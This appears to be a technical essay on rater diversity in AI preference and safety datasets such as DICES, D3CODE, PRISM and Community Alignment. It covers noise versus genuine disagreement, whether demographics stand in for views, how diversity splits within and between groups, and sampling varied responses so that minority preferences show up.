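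*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones, given a large enough budget and particular assumptions about two-way comparisons. This is compatible with the simulations, in which labelling more items was also better for accuracy.

Neither approach is designed to find rare views. The simulated Model B makes random errors, but a real model might match the majority and fail only where a small minority objects. Ten raters may be enough to detect random errors, but they will miss a view held by 5% of raters on 60% of items, as the earlier table shows.

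### When the same people rate many items

The early simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. In DICES-350, each person supplied 350 labels, and a strict rater is likely to be strict throughout. Suppose raters differ in how often they say "unsafe", with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If each panel has five people who judge all 350 conversations, the panels' average "unsafe" rates will have a standard deviation of 15/√5, or 6.7 points. Treating the 1,750 labels as the work of 1,750 people would give 15/√1750, or 0.36 points. As with Kish's effective sample size, more labels from the same five people would not reduce the 6.7-point figure.

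Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how this affects the required budget. They used bootstrapping, which creates new datasets by repeatedly drawing from a real one. They drew new labels for each conversation in one version, ignoring who had given them, and drew raters in the other, keeping each rater's labels on all the chosen conversations together. The table gives the smallest budgets needed to detect the better model on DICES when random changes affected 20% of the worse model's responses.

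| Metric | Ignoring who gave each label | Keeping each rater's labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Wins | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| KL divergence | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| F1 score | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

The F1 score, like accuracy, uses only the most common label on each conversation. Another metric, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the mixes of labels, needed 2,500 ratings either way.

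When the changes affected 30% of the worse model's responses, 1,000 ratings were enough by mean absolute error in both versions, but the best number of raters per conversation also rose, from 40 to 100. The effect was similar in the toxicity dataset, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers kept the batches together, the budget for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

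These results suggest that the advice to use more than ten raters is conservative for datasets where each person rates many items. The advice is also hard to test because few datasets have both enough raters per item and a record of who gave each label. Pandita and colleagues had to simulate large panels by drawing the same DICES raters more than once, which cannot add views that the original 123 people lacked.

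### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Some of the disagreement in DICES must be error. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences from mistakes, poor task design or unclear conversations. Their rule for combining answers also amplifies mistakes, because a single "yes" among 16 answers makes the overall label "unsafe". If a rater clicks "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions, independently each time, 15% of the conversations that the rater considers safe will be labelled "unsafe". Two such raters who agreed on which conversations were safe would still give different labels to about a quarter of them.

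These errors can look like a rare view, as can the votes of contractors who choose at random. If 5% of the labels on an uncontroversial reply are mistaken votes for "unsafe", every Hill number is the same as if 5% of the raters really thought the reply was unsafe. Order 0 is the most sensitive to these errors, because a single mistake can add a type. Order 2 has the advantage of being less sensitive to them. The errors are also a reason not to count every stray label as a view.

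Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of what developers record as preference may not be preference. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical material twice. PluriHarms consists of prompts that people rated for harm from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms.

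In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were all identical. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases too bland for anyone to have a real preference. In another 14, people seemed to be forming a view on the spot. For example, one participant gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

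PluriHarms provides less direct evidence, because no one rated an identical prompt twice. The analysis uses seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which the researchers considered equivalent. On those three, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. That looks like an error, but when the gap is smaller, a rater may have noticed a difference in wording that the researchers thought unimportant.

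A larger panel would average out such errors if they were random, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that they were not. Less consistent raters in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and severity may be partly arithmetic. Someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so in a dataset with many harmful prompts, severe raters will tend to look more reliable than moderate ones.

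This makes filtering risky for anyone who wants to preserve diversity. A developer who removed the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms would also remove many of the people who see less harm. In DICES, one reason for removing raters was that they had given every conversation the same label. A careless person would do this, but so might someone with a very permissive or very strict idea of safety. The experts' labels are another reason for caution about outvoting minorities. In 30% of the DICES-350 conversations, a safety expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd's majority chose "safe", so the expert agreed with the minority who chose "unsafe". The reverse happened in 4%. But these experts write the guidelines for raters, so their labels show how the company's policy applies, which may differ from what the public considers safe.

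Asking people the same question twice gives a better way to estimate the noise. Let w be the chance that one rater gives different labels on two occasions, and b the chance that two different raters disagree. If rater i chooses label k with probability pᵢₖ, and the answers are independent, then

b − w = Σₖ Var(pᵢₖ)

where the variance is taken across raters. The difference is the part of the Gini–Simpson index that comes from lasting differences between people. It separates wavering raters from firm opponents, which a reward model's single score cannot do. With a seven-to-three split, b is 0.42 in both cases, but w is 0.42 if every rater wavers equally and zero if every rater is firm.

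No one can calculate w for DICES-350, because each rater judged each conversation only once. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which would cost little. But raters may remember their first answers, which would make w too low and the lasting differences look too large.

The complete grid in DICES-350 is a partial substitute because an analyst can check whether the same people keep dissenting. Suppose 20 of the conversations concern one religion. A rater who slips at random on 5% of conversations would dissent on about one of the 20, and the chance of dissenting on ten or more would be less than one in ten million. If several raters dissented that often, random slips would almost certainly not be the reason. The raters might hold a rare view, or they might all have misread the question in the same way, and an analyst could not tell which from the labels alone.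 Written reasons like those in HelpSteer3-Preference would help.

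## D3CODE: do demographic groups stand in for views?

Developers who want a range of views usually recruit raters by demographics, because it is much easier to ask people their country, age and gender than to find out their views in advance. This works only if judgments differ between groups and are similar within them. D3CODE, a dataset from Google Research, has enough raters in enough countries to test this. Judgments do differ between regions, but raters disagree with people from their own region almost as often as with people from other regions.

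### Eight regions, 21 countries

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people through an online survey pool, with at least 500 from each of eight regions. They wanted each region's sample to be no more than 60% men or 60% women, and at least 15% people aged 50 or over, but missed the age target in Latin America (13%) and sub-Saharan Africa (10%). All participants had to report good English.

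The regional quotas made the pool very even. It has 7.99 effective regions at order 2, out of a possible eight, and 16.6 effective countries of residence out of 21. PRISM's participants live in 37 countries, but the effective number is only 7.4.

The raters judged 4,554 social media comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had released in earlier datasets. Davani and colleagues chose half of them because earlier raters tended to disagree about them, 40% because they mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and 10% because they contain moral language. The results therefore don't show how often people disagree about ordinary comments. Each person rated 35 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", plus five harmless ones to check their attention. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

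Raters could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2–4% in other regions. Women did so more often than men (5% against 3%), and people aged 50 or over did so slightly more often than younger people. Davani and colleagues dropped these answers from the rest of their analysis, which is common practice but removed a larger share of labels from some groups than from others.

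### How much regions and moral values explain

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the same raters' scores by region. On a scale starting at 0, the average was 1.19 in Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but only 0.80 in Oceania and in the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender or social status. They were somewhat smaller, but still clear, among the half of raters who had received a written definition of extremely offensive language.

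Some of the variation may come from who joined the study. Chinese raters gave the lowest scores of any country, below 0.6 on average, but two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, compared with half or fewer in every other country. The regional differences remained when the Chinese data were excluded.

With thousands of raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The gap between the highest and lowest regional averages is 0.39 points, while scores within those regions have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points. If we pooled equal numbers of ratings from the Arab countries and the Sinosphere, region would account for about 2% of the variance. Davani and colleagues' model attributes 39.5% of the variance to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. The share for individuals is 11 times the share for country and region combined, though some of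 it may reflect how people use the scale, since one person may give a 3 where another with the same view gives a 4.

The raters also completed a questionnaire about six moral values. Two of them, care for others and purity, partly explained the regional differences. People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the same gap in purity went with a 0.05-point difference. A country's average care score had no significant effect, but the estimate was 0.27 points, nearly twice the individual effect, and very imprecise because there were only 21 countries. Davani and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that individual values matter more than national ones.

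If individual values matter, grouping people by their values might work better than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the raters into six groups, each with similar answers to moral questions. They divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, a ratio that Prabhakaran and colleagues call the group association index. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

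The ratio ranged from 1.00 in the Sinosphere to 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa for regions, and from 0.75 to 1.46 for moral groups. Regions were therefore more consistently distinct, although one moral group was more united than any region. Members of another moral group agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

Even 1.36 reflects a small difference, between an agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.14 within sub-Saharan Africa and a corresponding score of 0.10 with other regions. People in the region disagreed with one another about 86% as much as they would by chance, and with outsiders about 90% as much.

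### Splitting diversity within and between groups

Ecologists similarly ask whether a region has many species because each forest has many or because species vary from forest to forest. They call the diversity of a typical site alpha, that of the whole region gamma, and the differentiation between sites beta. For raters, these are within-group, total and between-group diversity.

Many ecologists used to calculate the between-group part by subtraction, which distorts raw indices much as Jost's ratios did. If two equal groups of raters share no complaints, the between-group part of the Gini–Simpson index is 0.5 when each group makes a single complaint, but only 0.01 when each makes 50 equally common ones. Subtracting effective numbers instead makes the between-group part grow, from 2 − 1 = 1 in the first case to 100 − 50 = 50 in the second. Dividing them gives 2 in both cases, which is the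 number of completely distinct groups.

Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, therefore made the split multiplicative:

total diversity = within-group diversity × between-group diversity

Baselga (2010) also defended this version in *Multiplicative partition of true diversity yields independent alpha and beta components*, because its between-group part does not depend on how diverse the groups are internally. Other ecologists still prefer the additive version for some questions.

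The multiplicative rule also determines how to average the groups. Let group j make up a share wⱼ of the pool, and let λⱼ be the sum of its types' shares, each raised to the power q. If the groups have no types in common, the sum for the whole pool is Σ wⱼ^q λⱼ. Because diversities multiply, these sums do too, so the pool's sum is the within-group sum times a between-group sum. When every group has only one type, each λⱼ is 1 and so is the within-group sum, which means the between-group sum must be Σ wⱼ^q. For completely distinct groups, it has to keep that value however diverse they are internally, or the two parts would not be independent. Dividing gives

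λ_within = Σ wⱼ^q λⱼ / Σ wⱼ^q

At order 1, the result is simpler. Within-group diversity is the exponential of the groups' average Shannon entropy, weighted by size.

Suppose two equally large groups judge one item, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second call it unsafe. Each group has an entropy of 0.611, so within-group diversity is exp(0.611), or 1.84. The whole pool splits evenly and has a diversity of 2. Between-group diversity is 2/1.84, or 1.09, on a scale from 1 (identical groups) to 2 (no answers in common). The table compares this item with three others that also split the pool evenly.

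| Share calling the item unsafe in each group | Within-group diversity | Between-group diversity | Two people from the same group disagree | Two people from different groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% and 10% | 1.38 | 1.44 | 18% | 82% |
| 70% and 30% | 1.84 | 1.09 | 42% | 58% |
| 55% and 45% | 1.99 | 1.005 | 49.5% | 50.5% |

In the third column's 1.09 example, 88% of the entropy lies within the groups, despite the 40-point gap between them. The gap still matters, because a developer would label the item unsafe after recruiting only from the first group and safe after recruiting only from the second.

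The order affects the result here as well. In the 70–30 example, between-group diversity is 1 at order 0, because both labels occur in both groups, and 1.16 at order 2. Order 1 is the safer choice when groups differ in size, because within-group diversity can't exceed total diversity at that order. At order 2 it can. Suppose 90 raters split 70–30 in favour of "safe" and a second group of ten all say "safe". Within-group diversity at order 2 is then 1.71 and total diversity is 1.65, which would make the groups more diverse on average than the pool that contains them.

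Small groups can also make region seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose people in every region split evenly over a comment. With three raters from each of eight regions, the minimum in D3CODE, the Gini–Simpson index calculated from the raw shares would average 0.333 within regions and 0.479 overall, so region would appear to account for 30% of the disagreement. The version of the index that never draws the same person twice corrects this error.

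The same caution applies to single comments, because regions can split on them by chance. Davani and colleagues list some comments that divided the regions four against four, including one that blames feminism for the presence of transgender athletes. If opinion in every region were evenly split and three raters from each region judged a comment, the regional majorities would divide four against four 27% of the time by chance. Patterns across many comments are more reliable. One such pattern is that comments mentioning social groups caused the most disagreement between regions.

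### Group differences in chatbot safety

The studies behind DICES found clearer signs that groups judge differently. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues had 96 people in India and the United States rate 990 chatbot conversations. Forty people answered 24 safety questions about each conversation. Americans' answers were more similar to one another than Indians' were. Women's answers were very similar to one another and significantly different from men's, while the amount of disagreement among men varied widely.

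The researchers ran the task again four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. The published counts don't include how many questions each person answered twice, so readers can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from them.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) covers 1,340 conversations, each with 60 to 104 raters in the same two countries. It uses multilevel models, which estimate each group's tendency but pull the estimates for small groups towards the average. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues' summary, safety ratings differed little by ethnicity or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two. The differences also depended on the conversation, including how harmful it was.

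Ethnicity and gender can matter in combination even when neither matters alone. Suppose that in one ethnic group 60% of women and 40% of men call a reply unsafe, and in another group of equal size the figures are reversed. Both ethnic groups average 50%, and so do both genders. Between-group diversity is exactly 1 for either attribute alone and 1.02 for the four combinations.

Groups quickly become too small to study as attributes are combined, though. After cleaning, DICES-350 has about nine people in each of its 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and dividing them by gender would leave about four. Some groups that small will look distinctive by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues check for this by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, without changing the labels, and counting how often the shuffled groups look as distinctive as the real ones. This protects against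 chance patterns, but it doesn't show whether four people are typical of everyone who shares their age, ethnicity and gender.

### Can demographics predict one person's labels?

If groups stood in for views, a rater's demographics should help a model predict that person's labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they built models that assigned raters at random to groups of the same sizes.

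Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over using no groups or random ones. For women's labels, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. The paper's title refers to the ecological fallacy, a statistical term for the mistake of inferring what an individual does from a group's average. The term has nothing to do with ecology. For example, white raters may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but that doesn't mean any particular white rater will.

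This was a hard test for demographics, because the basic model had already learned from each rater's own labels, about 22 per person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tried to predict the labels of people whose labels the model had not been trained on. They used five datasets, including DICES-350, that together contain 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on each text along with either the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education, or just an identification number.

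For raters who had appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions, and the identification number improved them much more. For new raters, demographics gave a negligible benefit. To find out why, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had common combinations. The gains were largest for raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for the rest. The model had mostly learned to use demographics to identify individual raters. This is easy in a dataset like DICES, whose categories allow 216 combinations of gender, ethnicity, age and education, about twice the number of raters left in DICES-350.

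Raters' identification numbers also helped the model predict the mix of labels on texts that people disagreed about. A rater's past judgements therefore reveal much more about their views than their demographics do, at least among Americans. All five datasets used only American raters, so they can't show whether knowing a rater's country would help.

*When Does Demographic Information Help?*, a May 2026 study of hate speech, reports larger benefits from demographic information when raters mostly agreed on the training examples but disagreed on the test examples, when there was plenty of training data, and when the same demographic groups appeared in the training and test sets. Its proposed model relies mainly on the text and uses demographics to adjust the prediction when the text leaves it uncertain. The gains came mostly from contested examples.

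### Why both findings can be true

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much demographics explain raters' disagreement about the same item. After correction for small samples, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 1.7% in DICES or 2.6% in POPQUORN, another dataset of offensiveness ratings. Two raters agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and whether they belonged to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

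If 35% of pairs disagree on an item and the groups are equally large, 6.2% corresponds to a between-group diversity of about 1.03 at order 2.

An effect of this size can be real and still be useless for guessing what one person will say. Suppose 30% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group find a comment offensive. Whether or not we know a person's group, the best guess is "not offensive", which is right 65% of the time overall.

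It becomes useful when we want to predict the share of a group that will object. If we ignore the groups and predict 35% for both, we are off by five percentage points each time. The observed share among n people also varies by chance, so the expected squared error is

(error in the predicted rate)² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of individual answers around their group's rate. Demographics can reduce only the first term. For one person the second term dominates, but it shrinks as n grows:

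| People from one group | Squared error, ignoring groups | Squared error, knowing the groups' rates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2275 | 0.2250 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.0023 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0002 | 92% |

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models' predictions. When they gave models the raters' demographics and prompted the models to reason about the relevance of this information, the F1 score for individual labels rose only from 0.410 to 0.426, but the squared error fell by 11% for groups' average judgements and by 33% for the average of all raters. Models they had trained on the task became slightly worse at predicting individuals but also improved on the averages.

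The formula explains the improvement for groups better than the larger improvement for the whole pool, where the groups' differences from the overall average should largely cancel out. Part of the whole-pool improvement is probably mechanical. A model given no information about the raters gives the same yes-or-no answer for everyone who judged an item, so its predicted share of yes answers is always 0% or 100%, even if the real share is 40%. Anything that makes its answers vary can bring the predicted share closer to the real one. Randomly assigned profiles, like those in the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, would help separate this effect from that of real information about groups.

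Wang and colleagues found that models that reasoned about demographics were better than models without demographic information at predicting which groups tended to find comments more offensive. This is some evidence that the models had accurate information about those groups. They were much worse at predicting when a group would react unusually to a particular comment. Even the best results were less than four percentage points above chance.

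Demographics can describe groups without standing in for the views of their members. If 40% of a group would object, one rater chosen at random from it will raise no objection 60% of the time. Estimating an objection rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample of about 320 people from a group.

When a view is rare, the benefit of recruiting by group depends on how concentrated the view is in one group. Suppose 1% of a population holds a view, and a group makes up 5% of the population. A random panel of 20 will miss the view 82% of the time. If only members of that group hold it, a panel of 20 that includes five of them will miss it 33% of the time. But if they are twice as likely as the general population to hold it, the same panel will miss it 78% of the time.

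### Training models on one group's feedback

Small differences between groups might still matter if training carried them into a model's behaviour. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a model without safety filtering.

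According to the researchers' regression, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. In a model of ordered ratings, such percentages normally refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, not to the difference in average scores. Within each gender, political and ethnic group, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha.

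Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and repeated the experiment with seven models of different designs. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the responses. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and the gap was similar between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback, with the former scoring higher. Models trained on women's feedback were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

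These results show that models trained on different groups' feedback can behave differently, but not that one group gives better feedback. GPT-4o-mini applied its own standard of emotional awareness, which matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time. Black participants had a different standard from White participants, and might have preferred the model trained on their own ratings. The seven models also had the same raters, so repeating the training doesn't show whether another sample of liberals and conservatives would produce the same gap.

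How the researchers processed the ratings often had larger effects. The table shows how much training changed the original models' toxicity.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| All ratings, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| All except neutral ratings, merged into two points | −0.198 |
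| Majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority rating, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point scale. The training method mattered even more. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity about eight times as much as an alternative called GRPO.

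Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but their data support a narrower claim because some versions also used fewer ratings. Removing neutral ratings shrank the two-point dataset, and requiring unanimity discarded the roughly 85% of responses on which raters disagreed. Comparing average with majority ratings is fairer, since both are meant to give each response one label, and averaging reduced toxicity 45% more. But an average doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, the same as two ratings of 3. The advantage may instead come from keeping information about how strongly people felt.

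The experiment also provides little evidence about rare views. Each response had about three raters, so a view held by 5% of people would be missing from the ratings of around 85% of responses before anyone combined them. The researchers measured success by lower toxicity, so a model could do well on their test while ignoring a minority that objected to something else.

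## Community Alignment: when options and views resemble one another

Raters can only choose among the responses they see. If four replies to a grieving user all offer secular comfort, a religious rater and an atheist may pick the same one, and the data will not show that they wanted different things. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that language models tend to give similar responses even to everyday requests. They then built Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which the responses differ by design.

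### What people chose and what models wrote

The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a catchy blog headline, and chose their favourite of four short responses to each.

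One response was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. The researchers picked the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position on a scale was the average of their scores.

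People's scores were spread widely around the middle of both scales. The spread looked much the same in all five countries, so most of the variety lay within countries, as it did in D3CODE. Inglehart and Welzel's scales separate countries when people respond to survey questions about God or abortion, but apparently not when they choose between answers to everyday requests.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two scales. Only 41% of people's scores reached the models' lowest scores on both scales. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

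The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the default response, because it usually gave one end of the scale a second option. That removed 61% of Americans' choices and 35% of Indians'. If the prompts were divided evenly between the scales, a typical American had only about three scored choices on each. With so few, even people who chose at random would have averages with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread must be due to chance.

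Chance cannot explain why 21 models ended up in the same corner, though. Including the default choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but many people in every country remained on the survival side.

### Why similar responses hide different preferences

Suppose a pool is half religious and half secular. Given one reply that mentions faith and one that doesn't, 90% of the religious raters and 10% of the secular raters choose the first. The between-group diversity of their choices is 1.44 at order 1. If neither reply mentions faith, the two groups may choose alike, in which case between-group diversity falls to 1 and recruiting more raters from either group would not raise it.

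Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given value. With ordinary sampling, in which a model writes each response independently, only 15% of sets had a traditional response and 30% had a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. If every response had the same chance t of being traditional, then

1 − (1 − t)⁴ = 0.15

and t is about 4%. The same formula gives the chance that a small panel of raters includes a rare view. A preference can therefore go missing from a dataset because too few responses appeal to it, even when many raters hold it.

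The researchers used the opening prompts from PRISM to test the effect on training. They replaced PRISM's raters with a GPT-4o judge that favoured whichever response best expressed a chosen value. The judge made some mistakes, but it applied the same standard throughout, so differences between the results came from the responses rather than the raters. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often it preferred the answers of a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

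| Value the judge favoured | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's responses, from 21 models | Deliberately varied responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with traditional and survival values but not with the other two. PRISM's responses would have scored far higher on a diversity index that counted the source models.

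Zhang and colleagues' experiment used PRISM's prompts and responses but discarded its raters' choices, so it cannot show that the raters had similar values. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a later dataset on values, describes the result too broadly when it cites them as having shown that PRISM lacks value diversity.

### Asking one model for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they ask one model to write four responses at once and tell it that the responses should represent diverse values.

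One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four ordinary replies all began "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked for diverse values, one reply treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, and another offered to talk through the task. A third suggested working for just five minutes, and the fourth praised slowing down for its own sake.

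The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Matching these figures with independent sampling would take at least 23 responses per prompt for traditional values and nine for survival values. The real numbers are probably higher, because some prompts are much less likely than others to produce a traditional response.

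Results improved in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but not all. When they put ten examples in the small model's prompt instead of training it, the judge preferred its answers on survival values 42.8% of the time with the varied responses and 49.4% of the time with PRISM's. Gains were modest for secular-rational values, which the models already expressed by default.

The method still leaves 40% of sets without a traditional response. It also relies on the model to judge which values are diverse, so a view the model rarely encounters may never appear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the benefit only on Inglehart and Welzel's two scales. Because the instruction spreads the four responses over different values, only the raters' choices, not the mix of responses, can show how common each value is among people.

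### Who rated the new responses

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the opening turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response. In later turns, all four responses were deliberately varied.

| Country | All raters | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
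| India | 1,192 | 775 |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 |
| France | 505 | 225 |
| Total | 3,603 | 2,215 |
| Effective countries, order 2 | 4.47 | 4.13 |

The researchers selected the subset to match targets for age, gender and ethnicity within each country. This made the mix of countries slightly less even, so the subset is less diverse by country, although it more closely resembles each country's population. PRISM has 7.43 effective countries of residence at order 2, well above both the full Community Alignment dataset and the subset. Yet Community Alignment is probably better at revealing differences in values, because its raters had more distinct responses to choose from.

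The work was also spread among many people. The median rater made 67 comparisons, close to the mean of about 65. The busiest rater completed 249 conversations of two to four turns each, which is at most 996 comparisons, or 0.43% of the total. The effective number of raters at order 2 can't be lower than one divided by the largest share, so it is at least 234 and probably far higher. For Anthropic's early data, the effective number was at most about 31.

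Some groups are still scarce. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. India's raters were 69% male, and only about 50 of the 1,192 were 55 or older. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted written explanations they could check. They also removed more than 350 people for poor work, including some they suspected of using AI to write their explanations.

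At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can see how opinion splits on a single prompt. But the researchers told the model that wrote the shared prompts to avoid politics, human rights and physical health, among other subjects. The prompts with the most raters may therefore be among the least divisive. Raters also wrote their own prompts about things that mattered to them. *PLURAL* used only those prompts when comparing its data with Community Alignment, because the shared ones might not bring out people's values.

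### Leinster and Cobbold's measure

GPT-4o's four versions of "Of course!" have the same Hill number as four responses that differ in substance. Both sets contain four equally common responses, so both score 4 at every order. In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold adapted the formula so that similar types count for less.

Their measure requires a similarity matrix, Z, which is a table giving the similarity of every pair of types. The entry Zᵢⱼ is 0 if types i and j have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Every type has a similarity of 1 to itself. The expected similarity between type i and a randomly chosen individual is called the type's ordinariness:

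(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

A type is ordinary if many individuals belong to it or to types like it. Hill numbers average the rarities 1/pᵢ, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure averages 1/(Zp)ᵢ in the same way:

D_q^Z = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At order 1, where this formula divides by zero, the limit is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ). At infinite order, the measure is 1 divided by the ordinariness of the most ordinary type. If different types are not at all similar, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the measure is a Hill number. At order 2, the measure equals 1/(1 − Q), where Q is Rao's quadratic entropy with distances of 1 − Zᵢⱼ.

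Suppose a set contains two replies that encourage a break and two that urge the user to start work. The two replies in each pair have a similarity of 0.9, and replies from different pairs have a similarity of 0. Each reply has a share of 0.25, so its ordinariness is

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

All four replies are equally ordinary, so the diversity is 1/0.475, or 2.11, at every order. The set is slightly more diverse than two completely different replies because the members of each pair are not quite identical.

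Taking similarity into account never raises the diversity score, because a type's ordinariness is at least as large as its share. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the similarity-sensitive measure to places in AI-generated images, wrongly states that the Hill number, which ignores similarity, is always the smaller of the two.

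The measure also corrects for near-synonyms, which inflate a Hill number. If 60% of raters' complaints are about length, 30% about accuracy and 10% about tone, the order 2 Hill number is 2.17. Splitting the complaints about length equally into "too long" and "wordy" raises it to 3.57. With a similarity of 0.9 between the two new types, Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2.26. They use the same shares to show what happens when biologists reclassify one species as two.

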